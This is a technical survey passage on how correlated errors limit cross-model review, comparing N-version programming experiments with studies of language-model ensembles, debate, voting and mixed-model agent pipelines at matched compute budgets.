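Outside models raised only slightly more false alarms per review than Claude (about 3.8 against 3.6). But they labelled 55% of their false alarms major or critical, compared with 28% for Claude, so a programmer who starts with the most serious findings would waste more time on false alarms from outside models. Some of these alarms may be justified, because Song counted real defects as false alarms if they were not among the planted errors.

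An automatic checker can determine whether a function exists. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) compared one with a language model on code that used functions from a software library. Half of the calls that the model flagged as invented in one set of programs were valid, and the model missed eight calls that were invented. The automatic checker raised no false alarms. In scientific computing, a successful run proves that every function the program called exists in the installed version, so a Reviewer that reads the execution report doesn't need to guess whether those functions exist.

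Adding reviewers does not necessarily remove false alarms. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a supposed security flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. More than 80 agents agreed that the flaw was real, including some whose task was to refute it. A single practical test then showed that it did not exist.

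## How often different models make the same mistake

A second model can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same error. *Error correlation* is the tendency of two models to fail on the same problems, or in the same way, and it limits what cross-model review can achieve. Engineers encountered this limit decades ago, when they had separate teams write the same program to make software more reliable.

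### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the programs run on every input, and the system uses the majority output. If each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Most of the work is geometry, such as deciding whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each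 program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs.

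Some of the shared faults were numerical. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at the program's limited precision. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot to check for 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification.

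About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. One explanation they considered is that compilers and tests tend to catch unusual mistakes, so the remaining mistakes are disproportionately common ones. If this also applies to language models, the errors left after a program runs cleanly may be the ones a second model is most likely to share.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to supporters of N-version programming who disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded that several versions may still be more reliable than one, but less reliable than a calculation that assumes they fail independently would predict.

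### Some inputs are hard for everyone

People who never communicate can still fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, expressed this mathematically. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

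P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The effect is much larger for rare failures. In another example, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but when some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17 programs to do as well. On inputs where most programmers fail, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely.

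The same reasoning extends to two different language models, A and B. If θ_A(x) is the share of A's attempts that fail on problem x, then

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

For two sessions of model A, the last term is the variance of θ_A. Using a different model therefore reduces joint failures to the extent that the two models tend to fail on different problems. If B is most reliable on the problems where A is least reliable, the covariance is negative and the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

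### Nine packages that disagreed

Most scientific computing has no reference program to show which answers are wrong. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) compared nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, which oil companies use to map underground rock layers. Competing companies had developed the packages separately. Each package applied the same 14 published algorithms to the same data, with parameters fixed by a 46-page document.

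The packages agreed to within 0.001% after the first step, which only converted the data to another format. By the end they agreed to about one significant figure, and the nine final pictures differed enough to put a $20 million well in the wrong place. Differences between computers could not explain the disagreement, since the results of a single package run on different computers agreed to about four significant figures.

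Hatton reported several of the discrepancies to the developers, who found a fault in their code each time. Correcting the fault removed the discrepancy. The faults had been in the packages for some time, despite each company's testing procedures. An earlier report on the same packages, quoted in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), estimated that disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

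Comparing independent programs can therefore expose real errors in numerical software. But the experiment could not measure how many errors the packages shared, because packages with the same fault would have agreed. Hatton still concluded in *N-version design versus one good version* (1997) that several independent versions are more reliable than one good version.

### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

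In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 missile specification to coding agents running 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. The other 21 had 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the circle through (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.2) has a radius of 2.6, but a circle of radius 1 can contain all three points.

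A program from a different agent seems more likely to expose a mistake than another program from the same agent, but it often repeats the mistake. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of same-agent pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of cross-agent pairs. The two programs' failures were unrelated or tended to occur on different inputs in 12% of same-agent pairs and 32% of cross-agent pairs. These figures are rough because they come from only 21 faulty programs.

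Voting still reduced errors, from an average of 387 failed inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and two better programs can outvote it. Choosing a better agent would have worked at least as well, since none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

### Changing the model, the prompt or the language

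That experiment used a single specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. It discarded programs that failed basic tests, then compared which of the other tests each remaining program failed.

If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they would share F₁F₂/T failures on average by chance alone. With 20 tests, a program that fails four and one that fails five would be expected to share one failure. If they share three, the excess is about 2.5 standard deviations. The average excess across all pairs was 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

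The excess was lower for pairs of programs from different models than for pairs from one model, by 0.36 on ordinary tests and 0.78 on edge cases. Using a different style of prompt changed it by only 0.03. This is some of the clearest evidence that using different models varies the mistakes more than using different prompts does, although the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution and did not assign roles. Song's reviewers also overlapped more than expected by chance, but less between models than between sessions of one model.

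Taking a vote among five programs from one model achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% for groups that mixed models. The single-model groups were still right more often, with a reliability of 0.94 compared with 0.91. This is probably because more of the strong models' programs passed the basic tests, so more of the single-model groups came from strong models.

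Asking for the same answer in another form can also reduce shared mistakes. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal logic. When both translations in a pair were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time if they used the same formal language and 21.9% if they used two different ones. On a second set of tasks, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. The comparison held the model setting fixed, so the gain did not depend on adding another model. In scientific computing, a similar approach would have one model solve an equation twice with unrelated numerical methods.

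### Choosing the same wrong answer

When two models both get a problem wrong, comparing their answers shows that something is wrong only if the answers differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often wrong models give the same answer, using data from more than 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

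Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce shared mistakes. With other measured features held fixed, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on HuggingFace. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on HuggingFace. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

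This seems to conflict with Nogueira and colleagues' finding that the stronger models overlapped less with other models, but the two studies measure different things. Nogueira and colleagues counted which tests a program failed, and weak models often failed for the same simple reasons. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. For two strong models, these are mostly questions with a tempting wrong option, or perhaps a mistake in the answer key.

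Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate the two effects. If at least one of two models is wrong, the chance that both give the same wrong answer is

P(both wrong) × P(same answer, if both are wrong)

They also correct for tempting options by estimating from other models how often wrong answers to each question coincide.

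Tieman and Markou tried to predict which models fail together by measuring how well a file-compression program shrank two models' answers to everyday prompts when it processed them together. Answers that share patterns compress better together. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs whose answers shared fewer patterns chose the same wrong answers less often. The correlation between difference in patterns and shared errors averaged −0.22 after accounting for ability and similarity of meaning. Majority votes among five models chosen for sharing few patterns gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes among equally capable groups. The method could help in choosing a reviewer because it needs no test problems with known answers, but they did not test it on agents or programs.

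### What correlation costs

A standard statistical formula gives the number of independent models that K correlated models are worth. Suppose K models estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average and scatter around zero, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is then 1 + (K − 1)r times what it would be if the errors were independent. The effective number of independent models is therefore

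K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

Five models with r = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.67 independent models. With r = 0.2, they are equivalent to 2.78. Adding more models cannot raise the equivalent number above 1/r, so at r = 0.5 even a hundred models are equivalent to fewer than two independent models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a measured r for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent models. Part of this correlation arises because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

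The formula applies to averages and is only a rough guide to votes or reviews. It also leaves out errors that every model makes in the same direction. If five models all omit the same term from an equation, averaging their solutions does not restore the missing term.

For a yes-or-no outcome such as success or failure, it is easier to calculate how often two models fail together. If each is wrong with probability p and their failures have correlation r, then

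P(both wrong) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of problems. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of problems. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as many. Another assumption in the table is that when both models are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, as on Helm.

| Out of 100 problems | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 |
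|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| One right, one wrong | 32 | 16 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 2.4 | 7.2 |

### When two models agree

In this example, agreement between the two models makes an answer more likely to be right, but it is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. A single model's answer is right 80% of the time. An answer that both models give is right 96% of the time if their errors are independent and 91% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

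Agreement on a numerical result can be stronger evidence than agreement on a multiple-choice question. Two unrelated mistakes will rarely produce the same drag coefficient to four digits, but they can easily lead to the same option out of four. Models can still agree on a wrong number if they make the same mistake, such as misreading a boundary condition in the same way. Two solvers will also agree closely if they use the same first-order scheme on the same grid, because both will smear a front in the same way.

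Marinov (2026) similarly argues in *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* that when two models agree, the result is not a quirk of one of them but may still be false, so facts need checking against an outside source. Marinov also recommends that each model answer before seeing the others' answers.

That precaution matters because models can persuade each other of something false. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents running on different models answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading each other's answers between rounds. Unsupported claims spread, and confidence in them rose with repetition. A defence that combined outside checks with limits on unreliable agents reduced the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. Agreement after discussion is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate answers,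 such as those from a mixed ensemble that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes as non-communicating. In a system like Re4, the Reviewer reads the Programmer's code before judging it, so its approval is also weaker evidence than a matching result from its own solver.

### When two models disagree

If two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the models disagree on 20.8 problems. Each model is right on 8 of these, and both are wrong on the other 4.8. Always using the first model's answer gives 80% accuracy, and so does choosing between the two at random, so the second model doesn't improve accuracy unless there is some other way to resolve the disagreements.

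An outside check that always recognised a correct answer would raise accuracy to 88%, or to 96% if the errors were independent. A stronger model or a third vote could also settle some disagreements, but either might make the same mistake.

Disagreement between two models is most useful for deciding which answers to check. The first model's answer is wrong 62% of the time when the two disagree and 9% of the time when they agree. Checking only the disagreements covers about a fifth of the problems and finds 64% of the first model's errors. If the two models' errors were independent, it would cover a third of the problems and find 88% of those errors.

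Engineers have built systems that respond to disagreement between programs without deciding which program is right. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for too long, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two signalling programs turned the lights red.

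A simulation pipeline can instead look for the source of the disagreement. Hatton compared the seismic packages after every algorithm, which showed where each new discrepancy appeared. Solvers written by two models can be compared the same way if they report intermediate results, such as the boundary values, the solution after one time step and the total mass. If the boundary values already differ, the problem description can often show which are correct. If the solutions differ only later, refining both grids can show whether the difference comes from numerical error or from different equations.

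## Comparisons at equal compute and against the best single model

Calling a second model uses tokens, time and money that the first model could have used for another sample, a longer chain of reasoning or another review. To show that combining models helps, a mixed-model pipeline therefore has to be more accurate than its strongest model working alone on the same budget. Re4 and the simulation-agent papers do not include this test, but experiments on mathematics and exam questions come closer to it.

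### Compute and coordination

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits the lead of a multi-agent system over a single pass into two parts:

system − single pass = (system − best without communication) + (best without communication − single pass)

"Best without communication" is the highest accuracy that the same models and tools could reach on the system's budget if the agents never read each other's output, for example by voting. The first bracket is the coordination effect, which comes from agents reading each other's work. The second is the compute effect, which anyone can get by drawing more samples. Nobody knows the best possible accuracy without communication, so in practice the measured accuracy of a vote is used instead.

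In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), a single run was right 67.0% of the time, averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A majority vote among five agents' first answers, before they had read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time. The debate that followed lowered accuracy to 71.5% while using more tokens. Debate's 4.5-point gain over a single run therefore came from the extra samples, which added about 7.6 points before the debate lost about 3.1 of them.

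The same thing happened in many of the studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited. Fifty-three leads over a single pass disappeared against a sampled baseline, but only about 15 of them had been larger than chance could easily explain. Across 474 comparisons with a sampled or budget-matched baseline, the multi-agent systems trailed by 4.2 points on average and did not lead in 74% of them. The gap was only 1.2 points where the researchers had matched the budgets. These averages don't represent the whole literature, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one paper supplied 180 of the 516 multi-agent configurations.

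Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 250 difficult exam questions. A debate among five copies answered 56.7% correctly, while a vote among 16 independent samples answered 58.1% correctly with 29% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy could be chance, but the debate was clearly more likely to end in a unanimous wrong answer, which happened on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

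Tokens are only one of the resources that can differ. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six: thinking tokens, total tokens, dollars, elapsed time, independent samples, and calls to tools or verifiers. No experiment can match them all, so researchers should declare, before seeing the results, which ones they will match.

### When corrections outweigh the damage

Reading another agent's work can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let p be the agents' accuracy before they communicate, c the share of wrong agents that communication corrects, and m the share of right agents that it misleads. The change in accuracy is

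(1 − p) × c − p × m

which is positive only if

p < c / (c + m)

Suppose communication corrects 30% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones. Communication then raises accuracy only if it starts below a threshold of 75%. Agents that start at 70% accuracy gain 2 points, and agents that start at 80% lose 2 points. If the two rates stay the same in every round, accuracy moves towards 75%. A strong model therefore needs a more careful reviewer than a weak one, because more of its answers are right and could be changed to wrong ones.

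The formula also explains why swapping the writer and the reviewer gave opposite results in Xiang and colleagues' experiment on programming-contest problems. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 30% of the failed ones (c) and broke 12% of the working ones (m). Claude's starting pass rate of 91% was above the resulting threshold of 71%, so the review lowered accuracy. In the other direction, the published pass rates imply that Claude fixed about 79% of GPT-5.5's failed programs and broke about 6% of the working ones. GPT-5.5's starting rate of 72% was well below the resulting threshold of 93%, so the review raised accuracy.

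An outside check can raise the threshold by rejecting bad edits, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives how selective it has to be. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, 13 of its edits broke working ones. Review would have been worthwhile with a test that accepted every good fix and fewer than 3 of those 13 edits. For a solver, a grid-refinement study or a conservation check could filter edits this way, whether or not the reviewer was a different model.

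### Longer thinking and the cost of a handoff

The extra budget can also be used for longer reasoning. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems ...*, gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same number of thinking tokens on questions whose answers combine facts from several places. Single agents matched or beat the multi-agent systems in most comparisons, though the average difference in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit was only 0.7 points.

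Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. An agent writes its message from what it has read, so the message can't contain more information about the answer than the original text did. A single agent with the whole text should therefore do at least as well as a team that passes summaries. As Anchan and Sen (2026) point out in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, this conclusion assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of the text. When Tran and Kiela heavily corrupted the text, the teams did better than the single agent.

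Splitting the evidence among models can greatly reduce accuracy and use far more tokens. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five copies of Llama each saw only part of the evidence for a choice among four candidates. They used about 23,600 tokens to debate and chose correctly 18.2% of the time, less often than random guessing would. One call with all the evidence in the prompt was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens.

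Long tasks are different, because a model becomes less reliable as its context fills up. Anchan and Sen model a task as a chain of L steps. A single agent carries a growing record of its work, which makes each step a little more likely to fail. Fresh agents avoid this cost, but each one starts from a summary that may have lost something. To make the costs additive, they measure each step's unreliability as −log(probability of success). If unreliability grows in proportion to the length of the context, a chain with a fresh agent for every step wins when

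L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

Here h is the unreliability that one handoff adds, λ the unreliability that each token of context adds, s the length of a summary in tokens, and k the number of tokens that each step adds. With the illustrative values h = 0.02, s = 300, k = 400 and λ = 0.000005, the threshold is 21.5 steps, so a single agent should handle tasks of up to 21 steps. If each step added 4,000 tokens, as a simulation program and its log easily can, the threshold would drop to about 2 steps. But a summary of a program may also leave out more of the important details, which would raise h.

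Anchan and Sen had an agent update a ledger's balance after every transaction. Either one copy of the open model gpt-oss-20b processed the whole ledger, or a fresh copy took over after every five transactions.

| Transactions in the ledger | Correct final balance, one agent | Correct final balance, chain of fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

At 20 transactions the chain wrote twice as many tokens, mostly in its summaries, so that comparison isn't quite fair. At 100 transactions both systems wrote about 10,000 tokens per ledger, and the single agent had to read ten times as much. The chain's advantage there comes from fresh contexts rather than a larger budget. Re4's separate chat histories also provide fresh contexts, without a second model.

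Dividing the work can help much more when the task splits naturally. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, a 2026 audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, includes a task in which investors' transactions are scattered through long tables of prices. Voting among sampled GPT-5 answers solved 57.0% of the problems. A system designed by experts, which gave each investor's records to separate agents for extraction and calculation, solved 96.5% and cost only 16% more. The same design raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1% to 22.6%, so dividing the work did not make up for a weak model. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the system also had tools that the voting method lacked, which may account for part of the gain.

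Choi and colleagues' debates, Tran and Kiela's teams, the ledger chains and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's main experiment all compare copies of one model with that same model, so they show the effects of roles, messages and extra calls but can't show what a different model adds. The argument from information theory doesn't settle that question either. A second copy of a model has no information that the first copy lacks when both read the same text, but a different model may have learned something in training that the first did not.

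### Mixed teams against the best of their members

Yang and colleagues, who varied models and personas separately, found that a mixture of three small models scored up to 14.28 points higher than the best single one on a formal-logic test. This is the largest published gain over a team's best member in any of these experiments, but both the mixture and the single model were tested in debate, which worked poorly for the single models.

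The table shows the accuracy of teams whose agents each had a different persona. "Best single model" means whichever of the three models was most accurate when every agent in the team ran on it.

| Agents | Best single model, voting | Mixture, voting | Best single model, debate | Mixture, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2% | 48.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| 4 | 54.0% | 52.4% | 44.4% | 53.2% |
| 8 | 52.4% | 55.6% | 38.9% | 53.2% |
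| 12 | 54.0% | 57.9% | 42.9% | 54.8% |
| 16 | 54.8% | 54.0% | 46.8% | 51.6% |

The 14-point lead comes from the comparison with eight agents, where debate among the mixed models reached 53.2% and debate among copies of the best single model reached 38.9%. But eight copies of Llama 3.1 8B reached 52.4% by voting without debate. The debate ran for four rounds, so the mixture made about four times as many model calls as the voting copies and scored less than one point higher.

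When the mixture and the best single model both used personas and voting, the mixture was ahead with 2, 8 and 12 agents and behind with 4 and 16. Its average lead was 1.6 points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 126 questions, on which that lead would be two questions. Without personas, the mixture led the best single model's vote by 4 to 6 points at every team size above two. Personas removed most of that lead by improving the Qwen and Llama teams.

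The figures do suggest that one benefit of mixing models is a smaller loss from debate. At eight agents, debate scored 12 points lower than voting for the Qwen team and 17 points lower for the Llama team, but only 2 points lower for the mixed team. Different models may be less likely to converge on the same mistake when they debate. This matters for systems whose agents must communicate, such as a pipeline with a Reviewer.

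*Adaptive Coopetition* (Huang, Miin and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of different models with teams of identical models on difficult mathematics problems. Three agents worked in rounds. After each step, a small scoring model estimated how promising an agent's partial solution was. The agent then either merged its solution with the best one from another agent or asked another agent for criticism, whichever had raised its scores more in the past. A majority vote decided the final answer.

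A team of DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o reached 54%. Teams made of three copies of one model reached 52% with DeepSeek-V3, 51% with Gemma 3 and 42% with GPT-4o. Single models and simpler teams scored between 37% and 44%. The mixed team beat the best of these by 10 points, but three copies of DeepSeek-V3 beat it by 8, so mixing models added at most 2 points. Huang and colleagues did not match the costs of the teams, and they describe the cost of the method as considerable.

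Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested a small mixture of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 250 questions. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.175 lower than that between the errors of two copies of one model, but voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. Lower error correlation makes higher accuracy possible, but voting among models of this kind may not achieve it.

### Three models under the same caps

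The experiment that best isolates the difference between models comes from mathematics research. *EULER* (Ren, 2026) describes a system that works on open conjectures by translating them into another branch of mathematics, where better tools may exist, and then translating the result back. For instance, one agent might encode a question about groups as a finite search, and a program then looks for a counterexample. Other agents criticise the translation and verify that the result answers the original question.

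The system worked on 120 recent conjectures from combinatorics. Ren compared single models, one model in several roles, and different models in those roles. All conditions had the same caps on tokens, tool use, candidate solutions and cost.

| Condition | Conjectures resolved (mean) | Incorrect conclusions (mean) | Compute cost per conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 10.2 | 4.2 | $486 |
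| Model B alone | 9.8 | 3.8 | $482 |
| Model C alone | 8.9 | 4.6 | $477 |
| One model in several roles | 11.1 | 3.7 | $484 |
| Different models in those roles | 12.8 | 3.0 | $485 |

The three single models resolved 9.6 conjectures on average. Dividing the work into roles raised this to 11.1, and assigning generation, criticism and verification to different models raised it to 12.8. By this calculation, slightly more than half of the total gain of 3.2 came from using different models. The total gain over the best single model was 2.6.

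This design avoids most of the problems with the earlier comparisons. The budgets match, the roles stay the same when the models change, and the mixture of models beats its best member. The mixture also resolves more conjectures with fewer mistakes, so the gain doesn't simply come from accepting arguments more readily. The models in EULER's runs were also recent (Claude 4.8, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek).

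One weakness is that the study, like Re4, does not test each model in turn in every role. It has only one result for a single model in several roles. If model A can resolve more than 11.1 conjectures when it fills every role, some of the final gain of 1.7 comes from comparing the mixture with a weaker model.

The difference is also small, at 1.7 of the 120 conjectures. The full system resolved between 12 and 14 conjectures in each of five runs. If the single-model version varied as much over five runs, the difference would be about three standard errors, so it would probably recur on the same conjectures. It is much less certain to hold for other conjectures. In another comparison from the same paper, one system resolved 13 conjectures and another resolved 8, and the 95% interval for that larger difference still included zero.

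Ren adds that 10 of the 13 conjectures resolved in the main evaluation involved a handoff from one model to another. This is weak evidence that using different models helps, because a system that gives each role to a different model will have such handoffs in most of its successes, whether or not they help. The nine translations that a different model rejected early are more interesting, but a fresh session of the first model might have rejected them too.

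### Sampling only the best model

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case against mixing models. In a mixture-of-agents system, several models answer a question and another call combines their answers. Li and colleagues replaced the different models with repeated samples from the best one, a method they call Self-MoA. Self-MoA beat the mixture by 6.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, and by 3.8% on average on tests of knowledge, code reasoning and mathematics. They found that the quality of the individual answers mattered more than their variety, and that adding other models usually lowered the average quality.

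Sampling the best model several times and having a model combine the answers is not always the best use of a budget either, because the combining model can overrule a correct majority. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, a mixture-of-agents system built from copies of Llama scored 7.2 points lower than a vote among samples that used the same number of tokens.

The EULER and Self-MoA results are compatible, although they seem to conflict. EULER's three models were of similar strength, so replacing one with another did little harm. The system also had strong checks on its results, including the proof checker Lean and programs that reproduced a counterexample. Anchan and Sen cite a derivation by Maryanskyy and colleagues showing that variety in a team lowers accuracy when the method for selecting an answer is poor, and raises it once that method is good enough.

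In a hypothetical example, model A solves 70 of 100 problems and model B solves 60. Two samples from A are both wrong on 22 problems, while one sample from A and one from B are both wrong on only 16. Using both models therefore produces at least one right answer more often, but when only one of the two answers is right, a selector has to pick it.

| How often the selector finds the right answer | Two samples from A | One from A, one from B |
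|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 70 | 65 |
| 73% | 74 | 74 |
| 90% | 76 | 80 |
| 100% | 78 | 84 |

Adding the weaker model means solving 5 fewer problems if a coin toss picks the answer, and 6 more if the selector is perfect. Adding it makes no difference when the selector is right 73% of the time. If B were as strong as A and both were still wrong on the same 16 problems, the mixed pair would solve more problems with any selector better than a coin toss.

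In scientific computing, a residual, a refinement study or a comparison with measurements can often show which of two solvers is better. A second model's solver is then worth having even if that model is somewhat weaker. But if the two models disagree about whether a fluid should be modelled as compressible, the selector may be only another model's opinion. The argument for a second model is therefore that it may supply a better candidate where a check can recognise one. This benefit differs from the one in Re4, where the second model supplies the judgment.

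### When mixing should lose

Mixing should lower accuracy when a weaker model replaces a stronger one in a role that determines the result. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, for example, QwQ-32B solved 74.75% of the problems alone, and a team of three copies solved 80.5%. When QwQ replaced Gemma in the mixed team, alongside DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, the team solved only 52.25%, which is 22.5 percentage points lower than QwQ alone.

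Huang and colleagues attribute this to the majority vote, and a short calculation supports them. Suppose the strong model is right 75% of the time, each of the other two 40%, and their errors are independent. If two of the three must be right, the team succeeds with probability

0.75 × (1 − 0.6²) + 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.52

The first term covers the cases in which the strong model is right and at least one of the others agrees. The second covers those in which the strong model is wrong and the other two outvote it. The result is very close to the measured 52.25%, although the calculation ignores that the real agents also read each other's work. In this example, out of every 100 problems, the two weaker models overrule the strong one on 27 that it solved and correct it on only 4 that it got wrong.

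A pipeline has no vote, but some of its roles can affect the result more than a voter would. In Re4, a weak Consultant can ruin a run that strong models would otherwise complete, because no later role can send the plan back. A weak Programmer writes worse drafts, and a Reviewer can make up for only part of the loss. A weak Reviewer does little harm if the Programmer can reject its corrections, but a lot if the Programmer must apply them, as the threshold for corrections shows.

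Having one model take over a task that another has half finished can hurt performance, even if the new model is stronger. Anchan and Sen mention work by Ganz and colleagues on this problem. The chains in Anchan and Sen's own experiment avoided it because every agent ran on the same model.

A weaker model can be a good choice for a less important role because it is cheaper, as the mixed team in Dr. MAS showed, and the savings could fund more drafts from the strongest model. A mixture can therefore be more accurate than the best single model on the same budget, but less accurate with the same number of calls.

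Researchers who look for the best mixture also need to allow for luck. Three models can fill the Programmer and Reviewer roles in nine ways, and one of the nine will look best even if all are equally good. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search through 20 arrangements of agents, none of which was better than the baseline. Ignoring the search led to a false claim of an advantage 24.6% of the time, and accounting for it reduced this to 2.0%. The best single model can look better than it is for the same reason. A fair test would choose both the mixture and the single model on one set of problems, then compare them on another.
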